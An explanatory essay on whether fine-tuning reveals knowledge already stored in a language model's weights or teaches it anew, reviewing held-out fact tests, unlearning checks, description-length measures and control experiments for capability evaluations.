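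They also used Random Birthdays to check the test itself. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T, to find out whether T makes V easier to guess. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above 25%, but this is the best result from many training runs, so some of the excess is probably luck. Years has no equivalent check, because that would require a model that knew nothing about those events but was otherwise the same.

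For the opposite check, they needed a model whose weights still held facts that it failed to give. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. Then they trained it to stop giving some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%. Fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%, so the test did detect facts known to be in the weights.

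A held-out test can miss facts that a model has stored. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some of the facts (T) might not improve accuracy on the held-out ones (V). This can happen even without unlearning. Allen-Zhu and Li's model correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about biographies it had memorised almost perfectly.

Other researchers have judged unlearning by how quickly a model relearns what it was meant to forget. Deeb and Roger object that this approach has no reliable baseline. If a model relearns a set of facts in 50 training steps, we can't tell whether that is suspiciously fast without knowing how many steps it would take if the facts were gone, and usually we don't know. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, so a model that still holds the facts could look as if it had lost them.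 Testing on V doesn't depend on relearning speed. The model never trains on the facts in V, so the evaluator can train it for a long time without reteaching them.

### PaLM 2-S on held-out facts

We can read Gekhman and colleagues' results in the same way because their training and test facts did not overlap, although they were not studying unlearning. They fine-tuned separate versions of PaLM 2-S on each of four classes of facts and tested every version on all four. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts at early stopping. It omits the HighlyKnown test facts, on which every version scored at least 95%.

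| Facts in the training data | Held-out MaybeKnown | Held-out WeaklyKnown | Held-out Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| MaybeKnown | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| WeaklyKnown | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Unknown | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Natural mix | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

Every version trained on the same number of questions, in the same format and with the same mix of relations, so each had the same opportunity to learn that a question calls for a short answer. Yet the model got 69.9% of held-out MaybeKnown facts right after training on other MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. The extra correct answers weren't in the fine-tuning data, so apart from lucky guesses they must have come from pre-training. Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts therefore revealed more of this existing knowledge than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts did.

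Why they were better is less clear. One plausible reason is that for a MaybeKnown question, the model is often about as likely to give a particular wrong answer as the right one, since its answer changes with the prompt. Training on such questions would strengthen the model's preference for the stored answer. HighlyKnown questions would not have this effect, because the model already strongly favors the right answer.

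Gekhman and colleagues take the difference as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style and format, contrary to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If it taught only those, 6,142 HighlyKnown examples should have been more than enough, since LIMA used 1,000 examples for a much harder format.

By contrast, even after 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, accuracy on held-out Unknown facts was only 3.2%, and some of those correct answers will have been guesses at common answers. If fine-tuning confers facts, the model should do very well on the facts it was taught and very badly on other facts it didn't already know, as it did here.

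The classes may differ in their answers, even within a relation, and this could contribute to the gain of nearly 10 points on MaybeKnown facts. If MaybeKnown people are more often politicians and HighlyKnown people more often footballers, training on MaybeKnown facts could teach the model to guess "politician" more often. It would then do better on other MaybeKnown facts without recalling any more of them.

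### Training on three answers

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) avoided this problem in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and kept only those with the most common answer of each type, so every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They split the questions into a popular half and an obscure half by the subjects' Wikipedia page counts. The popular half includes the actor Vanessa Angel, with a count of 157,667, and the obscure half includes the actor Edwin Wallock, with 68.

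They then tested the fine-tuned models only on questions whose answers had not been used in fine-tuning. A model that just repeated its training answers would score zero.

| Training data | Accuracy on questions with other answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Obscure half | 37.4% |
| Popular half | 44.5% |

Fine-tuning on three answers more than doubled the model's accuracy, from 20.1%, on questions to which all three were wrong. Part of this rise probably comes from learning the format, because the untrained model had no solved examples in its prompt. But both halves had the same types of question and the same answers, so the 7-point gap between them must come from the subjects rather than from the format or common answers.

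The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. The gap appeared as the researchers included less popular questions. Training on famous subjects helped most with obscure ones, which counts against the simplest explanation, that a model does best on subjects like those it trained on.

The pattern also held on ordinary data sets. On history questions from MMLU, a 7-billion-weight Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data it found most familiar, 55.6% after training on the least familiar half, and 58.8% after training on everything. On the short-answer sets, a random half of the data did almost as well as the popular half, so a moderate number of well-known facts seems to prevent much of the harm. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* reports a similar ordering for 2,500 training examples of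 each kind. Known facts gave the best results, followed by a mixture and then unknown facts.

Obscure facts are more likely to be unknown to a model, but they can cause trouble even when the model knows them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on artificial facts, some of which appeared much more often than others. The model could produce all of them in the form in which it had learned them, so none was new to it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the common facts still gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rare ones, though the gap shrank with longer pre-training. How firmly a model has stored its fine-tuning facts therefore also matters.

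To explain this, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer, which is far simpler than any real language model. Each token $t$ has a fixed vector $\phi(t)$, and a matrix $W_V$ stores the facts. They define the salience of a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$ as

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^{\top}\, W_V\, \phi(s)$$

A high salience means that the subject by itself strongly favours the right answer. When the model gets a question, it divides its attention between the subject and the words that indicate the relation, such as "occupation". It gives a wrong answer if its attention to the subject is too low:

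$$\text{Att}_s \le \frac{d}{S(s,r,a)}$$

where $d$ is a constant. Suppose $d = 1$. A famous fact with a salience of 10 comes out right unless attention to the subject drops to 0.1, while an obscure one with a salience of 2 is already lost at 0.5. The matrix $W_V$ is the same throughout, so the weights still hold both facts when the model gets them wrong.

Each training example shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. That is the name for Vanessa Angel, but the model has stored so little about Edwin Wallock's name that the word "occupation" may predict the answer better, because many people in the data are actors. The shift applies to every question about occupations, including those about people the model knows. In the 7-billion-weight Llama model, attention to the subject was lower after training on the obscure half. Dang and colleagues also found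 reduced attention to names, though their results suggest this reduction isn't the whole cause in real models.

A held-out score depends on which facts were used for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues started from the same model each time, so its original weights held the same facts whether it later scored 37.4% or 44.5%. An evaluator who had fine-tuned it only on the obscure half would have underestimated what it knew. After allowing for guessing, held-out accuracy is best treated as a minimum estimate of the model's original knowledge.

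### Counting what carries over, in bits

Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a model was to the right answer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues proposed a finer measure, excess description length, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It is meant to capture how much a model has learned from its training data that also helps it with new examples.

The measure is based on prequential coding, a name that comes from "predictive" and "sequential". It extends the code for sending one answer between two people with identical copies of a model to a whole training set, of which the receiver starts with only the questions. After each answer, sender and receiver train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The copies stay identical, and answers become cheaper to send as the model learns to predict them. The total cost of $n$ answers is the prequential minimum description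 length:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss in bits on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that example. Both parties can then train for more epochs at no extra cost, because the receiver already has all the answers. If $\theta^*$ stands for the final weights and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ for the average loss on held-out examples, the excess description length is

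$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The subtracted term is the code length of $n$ new answers under the finished model. The difference is the part of the original code length that training has turned into better predictions on new examples.

In one constructed example, a model trains on 100 facts it doesn't know, in a format it does. Each new answer takes 10 bits to encode because learning one fact doesn't help the model predict another. In a second constructed example, a model trains on 100 facts it already knows but has to give them in an unfamiliar format. The first ten answers take 5 bits each while it learns the format, and the remaining 90 take 0.5 bits each.

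| | First 10 answers | Other 90 answers | MDL | Cost of 100 held-out answers | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 100 bits | 900 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Known facts, new format | 50 bits | 45 bits | 95 bits | 50 bits | 45 bits |

With enough epochs, the first model can reproduce all 100 new facts. Each held-out fact still takes 10 bits to encode, so the model's excess description length is zero. The second model has learned no facts, but its excess description length is 45 bits because the format it learned applies to every new question.

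Excess description length therefore does not detect that a model has been taught isolated facts. Donoway and colleagues prove a more general result: the expected value is zero whenever the training labels are random and independent of the test labels. Arbitrary facts are not random in the ordinary sense, but, like random labels, they do not help predict one another. The measure can even be negative. If memorising the new facts made the model so overconfident that each held-out answer took 12 bits to encode, the result would be 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 bits. Donoway and colleagues' proof that the expected value is never negative assumes that training does not, on average, worsen predictions on new examples, and they note that memorisation can break this assumption.

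The 45 bits aren't a reliable sign of revealed knowledge either. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or putting all answers into a standard form, so that format learning doesn't distort the result. If that worked perfectly here, each known fact would take 0.5 bits from the start, and the excess would be zero in both examples. The measure also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made the model need 20 examples to learn the format, the total would be 140 bits and the excess would double to 90, although the model would end up no better than before.

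### What counts as a new example

The zero for unknown facts also depends on testing the model on different facts. Donoway and colleagues analyse another case, in which the training and test examples all come from a fixed stock of $K$ concepts. The model learns a concept the first time it meets it, and after that each example of the concept costs $\Delta$ bits less. After $n$ random examples, the expected value is approximately

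$$\text{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right]$$

If we treat the 100 unknown facts as the concepts and set $\Delta$ to 10 bits, the excess description length is about 264 bits after 100 random examples and 960 after 500, and it approaches 1,000 as the examples cover all the facts. The facts now count in full because the test includes the ones the model trained on. But we lose the advantage of a held-out test, where a right answer can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

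Another option is to use the total number of bits without subtracting anything. In the constructed examples, the total was 1,000 bits for the unknown facts and 95 for the known ones, which separates them well. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this kind of estimate on data with a known information content. The researchers assigned one of 16 labels to each of 192 pairs and taught a model 128 of these assignments. Each independent choice among 16 labels takes 4 bits, so 128 of them amount to 512 bits of what are, in effect, arbitrary facts. In other conditions, a rule generated the labels from fewer independent choices, down to a single one. The prequential estimate ranked all five conditions correctly and was between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true figure.

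To get that result, the researchers encoded later parts of the data with the original model instead of the fine-tuned one whenever that gave a shorter code. Training on arbitrary labels had presumably made some later labels harder to predict, which would otherwise have inflated the estimate.

A high total number of bits needed to transmit the facts still doesn't prove that they were absent from the weights. Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.012 to "Volvo" as the maker of the Volvo B58, so transmitting that answer would take 6.4 bits. By this measure, the fact would have looked largely new, although a classifier could pick out the right answer from the model's hidden states.

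*Bits That Count*, which appears to be the experimental companion to Donoway and colleagues' paper, applies excess description length to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments on what the models knew beforehand support a causal link between prior knowledge and the amount of information needed. In a preview of the companion results, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model multiplication in another notation reduced the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

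Most of these tasks involve skills that carry over from one example to the next, so they are a fair test of the measure for its intended purpose but offer little evidence about isolated facts. The nearest thing to a test of such facts is a control in which the researchers shuffled the training labels. Excess description length fell to almost zero, as it did in the constructed example.

Another approach is to severely limit how much information fine-tuning can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 320 facts at 10 bits each, and in practice they would hold far fewer. If a model trained this way started correctly answering thousands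 of additional questions about arbitrary facts, nearly all of those answers would have to come from the weights that training did not change.

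## Does the difference in speed show that fine-tuning reveals what a model already knew?

Models fit Known facts within a few epochs and need many more for Unknown ones. It is tempting to use this finding in reverse and treat quick learning as a sign of prior knowledge. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model briefly and sees its score jump could then conclude that the original weights held the answers. The reasoning has four steps:

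1. A model fits facts it knows faster than facts it doesn't know.
2. It does so because it has nothing new to store.
3. So if a model fits something quickly, it probably knew it already.
4. So if brief fine-tuning raises a model's score, the training has revealed knowledge and not conferred it.

The argument is most convincing as a claim about odds. Let $K$ mean that the model knew a fact before fine-tuning, and $Q$ that it fitted the fact quickly. Then

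$$\frac{P(K\mid Q)}{P(\text{not }K\mid Q)} = \frac{P(Q\mid K)}{P(Q\mid \text{not }K)}\cdot\frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not }K)}$$

Suppose that within five epochs a model fits 90% of the facts it already knew and 10% of those it didn't. If it fits a fact that quickly, the odds that it already knew the fact go up by a factor of nine. If the model knew half of the facts in the data set, it already knew 90% of the ones it fitted quickly. But if it knew only 5% of the data set, it already knew only 32% of them. So even in this form, the argument can fail in a field where the model knows little.

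### What the model still has to store

The difference in speed is well established, although for HighlyKnown facts it is partly true by definition. It is harder to show that models learn known facts faster because they have nothing new to store.

PaLM 2-S could already produce HighlyKnown facts, so fine-tuning had little to reveal there. Multiplying each class's share of the questions by the model's accuracy on it after fine-tuning on a natural mix gives that class's contribution to overall accuracy. HighlyKnown facts contribute about 24 of the 42 percentage points, MaybeKnown facts about 16, WeaklyKnown facts about 2, and Unknown facts less than 1. If fine-tuning reveals knowledge, it does so mainly for MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had answered correctly only some of the time.

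In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how quickly a model learns such half-known facts. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary that gives every sign of disease an arbitrary number. For example, ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 50 times for the number of each of 800 terms, and counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on all 800 terms for 20 epochs, with five wordings of each question.

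The model's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. On average, it took 11.4 epochs to learn a term for which it had no latent knowledge and 2.9 epochs to learn one for which it had some. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those it had got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epochs and the rest took 3.4. So the model learned faster when its prior knowledge was stronger, as we would expect from the argument.

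Luck explains little of this. The vocabulary has 18,961 terms, so 50 random guesses would include the right number only about 0.3% of the time. One correct number in 50 is therefore much better evidence of a stored trace than one correct occupation in 170.

But the model did have something to store. If it gives the right number once in 50 attempts, specifying the answer takes about 5.6 more bits, compared with 14.2 if it is guessing among all the terms. Fine-tuning on a partly known fact adds the missing bits. The second step should therefore be that the model has less to store, which makes the difference between strengthening an old fact and storing a new one a matter of degree.

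Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model also learned terms faster when they had more disease annotations in curated databases. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of this count multiplied the rate of learning by 2.4, even after they adjusted for latent knowledge, which multiplied it by about 2.7. It may be easier for a model to learn to attach a number to a well-documented term, or the weights may already have held traces of those numbers that were too faint to appear in 50 samples. The first explanation would weaken the argument that fine-tuning reveals existing knowledge and the second would strengthen it, but we can't tell from the experiment which is right.

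### Facts that are stored but never produced

Llama's weights may have held some of the terms it never got right. Gekhman and colleagues found that other small models' internal states can rank an answer above every alternative even though the models almost never output it. If a model fits known facts faster because it has less to store, it should also fit these unexpressed facts faster than facts its weights lack.

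No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly. Researchers could collect facts that a model never produces when asked, use Calderon and colleagues' passage test to identify which ones it has encoded, and fine-tune it on both groups together. They would have to match the groups on how famous the subject is and on how long and how common the answer is, because each of these could also affect how fast the model learns a fact.

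The closest experiment to such a test involves an ability rather than facts. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small language models to write simple stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then to start again. They gave the same final training to a control model whose pre-training data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the two suppressed models that began this last stage at the same level as the control.

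| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, first run | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, second run | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models behaved alike at the start, but the two that had once written twists learned to write them faster than the control did. The control eventually caught up, so only the early speed distinguished the models that had the ability before. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. The training loss is stronger evidence of the same difference. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

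This is good evidence that an ability can persist while suppressed and speed up relearning. The result may not apply to a fact that a model encodes but has never been able to recall. The suppressed models had once written twists in response to the same instructions, so the link from instruction to story already existed. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with one fixed biography per person, the model could name an employer only after reading all the details that preceded it in the biography. To answer from the person's name alone, the model would need a link that pre-training had not built. Building that link might take as long as learning the employer of someone the model had never read about. If so, the prediction would fail even though the weights held the fact.

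Calderon and colleagues recommend more data or a larger model for facts that are missing, and better post-training for facts that a model has but can't recall. Testing the prediction would also show how much ordinary fine-tuning can help with recall.

### A new rule from a few examples

Suppose we fine-tune a model to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, so that it replies "No" when asked whether Paris is in France. A few examples would probably be enough to make it answer thousands of other questions incorrectly, although nothing in pre-training had disposed it to do so. It would have learned this quickly from the fine-tuning data.

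*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains why bringing out an existing ability takes so few examples. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but it may rule out half of the rules that the model could be meant to follow. If 1,024 rules are equally likely, ten well-chosen examples single out one of them, and that rule then applies to every question. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may show which kind of reply is wanted. However, the same calculation applies if the examples single out a rule that the model can represent but has never followed.

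The best reply is that the model still supplied nearly everything. To give the wrong answer about Paris reliably, it needs the right answer and some representation of opposites, and fine-tuning only had to join the two. Quick learning therefore shows that the components were already there, even if the combination is new. This seems right, but evaluators often want to know about the combination. A model that has knowledge of chemistry and can follow a recipe may or may not be able to plan a synthesis.

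The objection is weaker for arbitrary facts. No rule would let a model work out that Benedict is in Hubbard County, so a model that quickly fits hundreds of such facts can't be doing it by learning a rule.

Llama may just be a fast learner, however. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's accuracy figures imply that it had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 medical terms. Around the fourth epoch, it was learning the other terms at a rate of 9.7%, or about 70 terms, per epoch. It therefore learned more terms it had shown no knowledge of in that one epoch than the total number it had shown any knowledge of. Anyone who assumed that Llama already knew every term it learned by the fourth epoch would have been wrong about most of them, unless its weights held many numbers that never appeared in the samples.

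Whether a model learns something "quickly" therefore depends on what it is compared with. Jain and colleagues used a control model for this comparison. For facts, an evaluator can mix invented facts of the same form into the fine-tuning data and measure how long the model takes to fit them. If it fits the real facts much sooner, prior knowledge is a likely explanation, though familiar names may also help. If it fits both equally soon, its speed is no evidence that it already knew the real ones.

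### Abilities that surface late

Slow learning can also mislead. An evaluator who sees only a small gain can't safely conclude that the model knew nothing more, because some knowledge may surface late. Late-surfacing knowledge doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't claim that everything a model knows will surface quickly.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked them for small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers either exaggerated the colour values in the prompt or adjusted the model's internal representation of the prompt, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

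The gap was much wider for photographs of celebrities. The training data contained no women with hats. Ordinary prompts for that combination still failed after two million steps, while adjusting the internal representation began to work at around 500,000 steps.

The adjustments alone can't explain the models' success, because the same adjustments failed earlier in training. The models must have learned something by the time the adjustments worked. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes prompts and put it into earlier versions. These versions could then draw small blue circles, starting from about the same point in training at which the adjustments had begun to work. Most of the later training seems to have gone into connecting the prompt to an ability the model already had.

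These were image models in their original training, and combining size with colour is different from remembering a fact such as a county. But facts can behave similarly. Fine-tuning on questions failed to bring out the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies.

### What carries over from facts to skills

Whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred the answers behind a model's overall score on arbitrary facts depends mainly on what the training data contained, and much less on the number of epochs.

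A model has to learn each arbitrary fact separately. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* compares this to collecting a set of coupons, where someone who draws at random from 100 equally likely coupons needs about 519 draws on average to get them all. The training data must include every fact at least once, and the model usually needs several passes over the data to fit it.

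Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran a held-out test with the Gene Ontology, another vocabulary of numbered terms. They fine-tuned Llama on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before. Over 20 epochs, it gave the right number for 22 of these (5.8%) at least once. Most were among the 40 or so terms it had latent knowledge of, and half of them appeared by the third epoch, so fine-tuning did reveal some facts early on.

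However, fine-tuning revealed few of them, and it also made the model lose some correct answers. Of 43 terms that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at some point, mostly ones outside the training data. By comparison, accuracy on the medical terms the model trained on rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. If those terms behave like the Gene Ontology ones, all but a few percentage points of that rise came from the training data.

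Skills don't divide up this way. Success on held-out sums, for example, could come from a rule learned in pre-training or in fine-tuning. A model may also score well by using a different skill from the one the test is meant to measure. Jain and colleagues trained models to count the letter *a* in a string of letters, then fine-tuned them to count *b* on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. Models with little earlier practice at counting *b* did well only on strings with that pattern, apparently because they had learned to count *a* and add one. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 of the model's neurons, it went back to counting *a*. The model would have scored well on a test made of similar strings, even though fine-tuning had neither revealed nor conferred an ability to count *b*.

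Comparing with a control model and counting bits do work for skills as well as facts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* lists two signs that distinguish elicitation from teaching. When fine-tuning brings out an existing skill, the model absorbs steadily less information per example as the data set grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new skill, the information absorbed per example rises at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the skill's parts.

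The other sign appears when researchers train only a small set of added weights. This works as well as full fine-tuning until the information to be stored exceeds a limit, which the paper puts at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for existing skills and more than 1 bit for new ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* is broadly consistent with this. According to its abstract, training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of randomly chosen weights recovers 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

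These measures are better evidence than the number of epochs because they account for how much the data could have taught. But they don't remove the doubt about new rules. *Bits That Count* reports that existing abilities take few bits to bring out, but new abilities could take few bits too. A model can learn to answer with the opposite using a few bits, and whether we call that an existing ability depends on whether we mean the components or their combination.

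### What a model can practically produce

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes to draw the line elsewhere. It asks whether the model could already produce the behaviour in practice and leaves aside how fast it learns. The paper borrows its mathematics from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and high disorder. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $E(x,y)$ be an "energy" that is low for responses the training favours. If training also penalises moving away from the original model, with a strength $\beta$, the best new distribution is

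$$q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind multiplies the old probabilities by new weights. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the result is

$$\log\frac{q^*(a\mid x)}{q^*(b\mid x)} = \log\frac{p_0(a\mid x)}{p_0(b\mid x)} + \frac{E(x,b)-E(x,a)}{\beta}$$

When Gemma was asked who made the Volvo B58, "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 4.15, so "Volvo" overtakes "BMW" once training favours it by more than $4.15\beta$. Near that threshold, a small increase can turn a rare answer into the usual one. A score may therefore jump even though training has only reweighted answers the model could already give.

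In reinforcement learning, the energy is the reward with its sign reversed. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples determine it:

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of responses in the training examples. If the examples contain a response that the original model would almost never give, the required energy becomes very large, and describing the training as a reweighting of old behaviour no longer makes sense.

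A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking almost nothing is out of its reach. The paper therefore introduces *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. Training that reweights behaviours within this set is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. There are four cases:

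- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training makes it steadier.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so the model needs search, tools or feedback along the way.
- The model gives the behaviour no real probability, so it needs new information or a different kind of training.

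On this view, supervised fine-tuning is not automatically elicitation, because the loss function is the same whether the examples come from the model itself, a person, a stronger model or a long search. This is plainly right for facts, since GPT-3 could not have produced the invented celebrities' biographies before it trained on them. However, the paper argues a position and reports no experiments of its own, and it offers accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it.

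The idea also doesn't quite match the distinction between revealing and conferring. Suppose a model has stored only that Benedict is in Minnesota, and guesses evenly among the state's 87 counties. In 170 attempts, it has an 86% chance of saying "Hubbard County" at least once, so the answer lies within its accessible support. Fine-tuning it to give that answer every time would count as elicitation, although the training data supplied the choice of Hubbard over the 86 other counties. Conversely, a fact that the weights hold but the model practically never produces lies outside the accessible support, so fine-tuning the model to produce it would count as creation.

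The classification also changes with the number of attempts. If an answer has a probability of 0.001, 170 samples have a 16% chance of including it, and 10,000 will almost certainly include it. This is a sensible way to classify what somebody with a given budget could get out of a model, but it can't show where an answer came from.

### Being able to answer and being able to learn to

Aristotle drew a distinction in *De Anima* (II.5) that helps explain why quick learning is weaker evidence than it seems. He described three senses in which someone can be called a knower. In the first, the person is a knower because human beings can acquire knowledge. In the second, the person has learned grammar and can use it at will, as long as nothing external prevents it. In the third, the person is using that knowledge now to recognise a letter. A person has to learn grammar to move from the first sense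 to the second, but needs no further learning to use it.

Fine-tuning confers a fact when a model that could only learn the answer becomes able to give it. It reveals a fact when a model that already had the answer starts to use it. Either change may happen quickly, so speed alone doesn't show which one occurred. Soft iron is easier to magnetise than hard steel, but it doesn't attract nails until it has been magnetised. Similarly, a model may need only two examples to learn an answer without being disposed to give that answer before it sees them.

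Facts that are encoded but not recalled fit Aristotle's scheme less neatly. The model has the fact but can't produce it on demand, and the obstacle is internal. The model is still more like a person who knows grammar than one who could learn it, because the answer doesn't have to come from outside it.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a word they give a technical meaning suited to machine learning. Their proposal explains why evaluators keep testing a model after a plain prompt fails. A model that rambles when asked where Paris is may not be attempting the task, and fine-tuning on other cities gets it to do so.

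PaLM 2-S, by contrast, was already trying to name a place when asked about Benedict, since its answers included Louisiana and Texas, but it was failing. Fine-tuning on the right county enabled it to succeed, which gave it a capability it had lacked. An evaluator who uses fine-tuning to get a model to "try" therefore has to make sure that the training data don't also supply what the model needs to succeed.

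A model's ability to learn may still be worth measuring. If a model needs only 50 examples to acquire some dangerous skill, anyone who has those examples and can fine-tune it is close to having the skill. But the risk comes from the model and the data together, so it depends on how hard the data are to get.

### From 20 to 60 per cent

In the earlier example, a model goes from 20 to 60 right answers out of 100 on a hazardous subject. Suppose the questions ask for obscure facts and the model trained for three epochs on questions from the same field. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 8 to 10 points, so the rise is real. The evaluator wants to know whether the original model already knew the additional answers.

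The short training time is only weak evidence that the model already knew the facts, since a model can learn many new facts in three epochs. The table lists some controls that would help test this, with possible results for each.

| Control | Possible result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the original model again, with solved examples in its prompt and time to think | 55% | The original model could already give most of the answers. The plain prompt had understated what it knew. |
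| Fine-tune a copy on questions in the same format from an unrelated field | 55% | Learning the format was enough to bring out most of the answers. |
| Split the field's facts at random, fine-tune on one half and test on the other | 60% on the held-out half | The original weights held most of the additional answers, provided that they are hard to guess. |
| The same random split | 60% on the trained half, 22% on the held-out half | The training data supplied nearly all of the gain. The weights may still hold other facts that this training did not bring out. |
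| Give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never saw the field in pre-training | 60% | The gain is no evidence of prior knowledge of the field. |
| The same comparison model | 25% | Pre-training on the field made the difference, by storing the answers or by making them easier to learn. |

The random split is the most useful of these for single facts. The evaluator has to remove training questions that state a test answer in other words, and check how many answers a model could get by naming the most common ones. Suppose a model that scored 20% before training scores 60% on the trained half and 40% on the held-out half afterward. Because the halves are random, about 20 points of the 40-point gain on the trained half would probably have come without teaching the model those facts, and the other 20 came from training on them.

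If the comparison model scores only 25%, the random split can also help show which explanation is right. A high score on the held-out half would mean that the original model had stored the answers. A low score would suggest that it had learned the trained facts more easily because it knew the field, though it could also have stored the answers in a form that training on the other half doesn't bring out.

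The split works less well if the questions require a method, such as calculating a dose, because training on one half may teach the method for the other. The comparison model is then the better control, but few evaluators can afford to pre-train one. It is cheaper to add questions that use the same method on invented substances. If the fine-tuned model can answer those, it has a method that works without stored facts about the substance, though the evaluator still won't know at which stage of training the model learned it.

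An evaluator who has run none of these controls can still report that the model scores 60% after fine-tuning on that data set. If the data are easy to find, that score may be reason enough for caution, even if the original weights held none of the additional answers.
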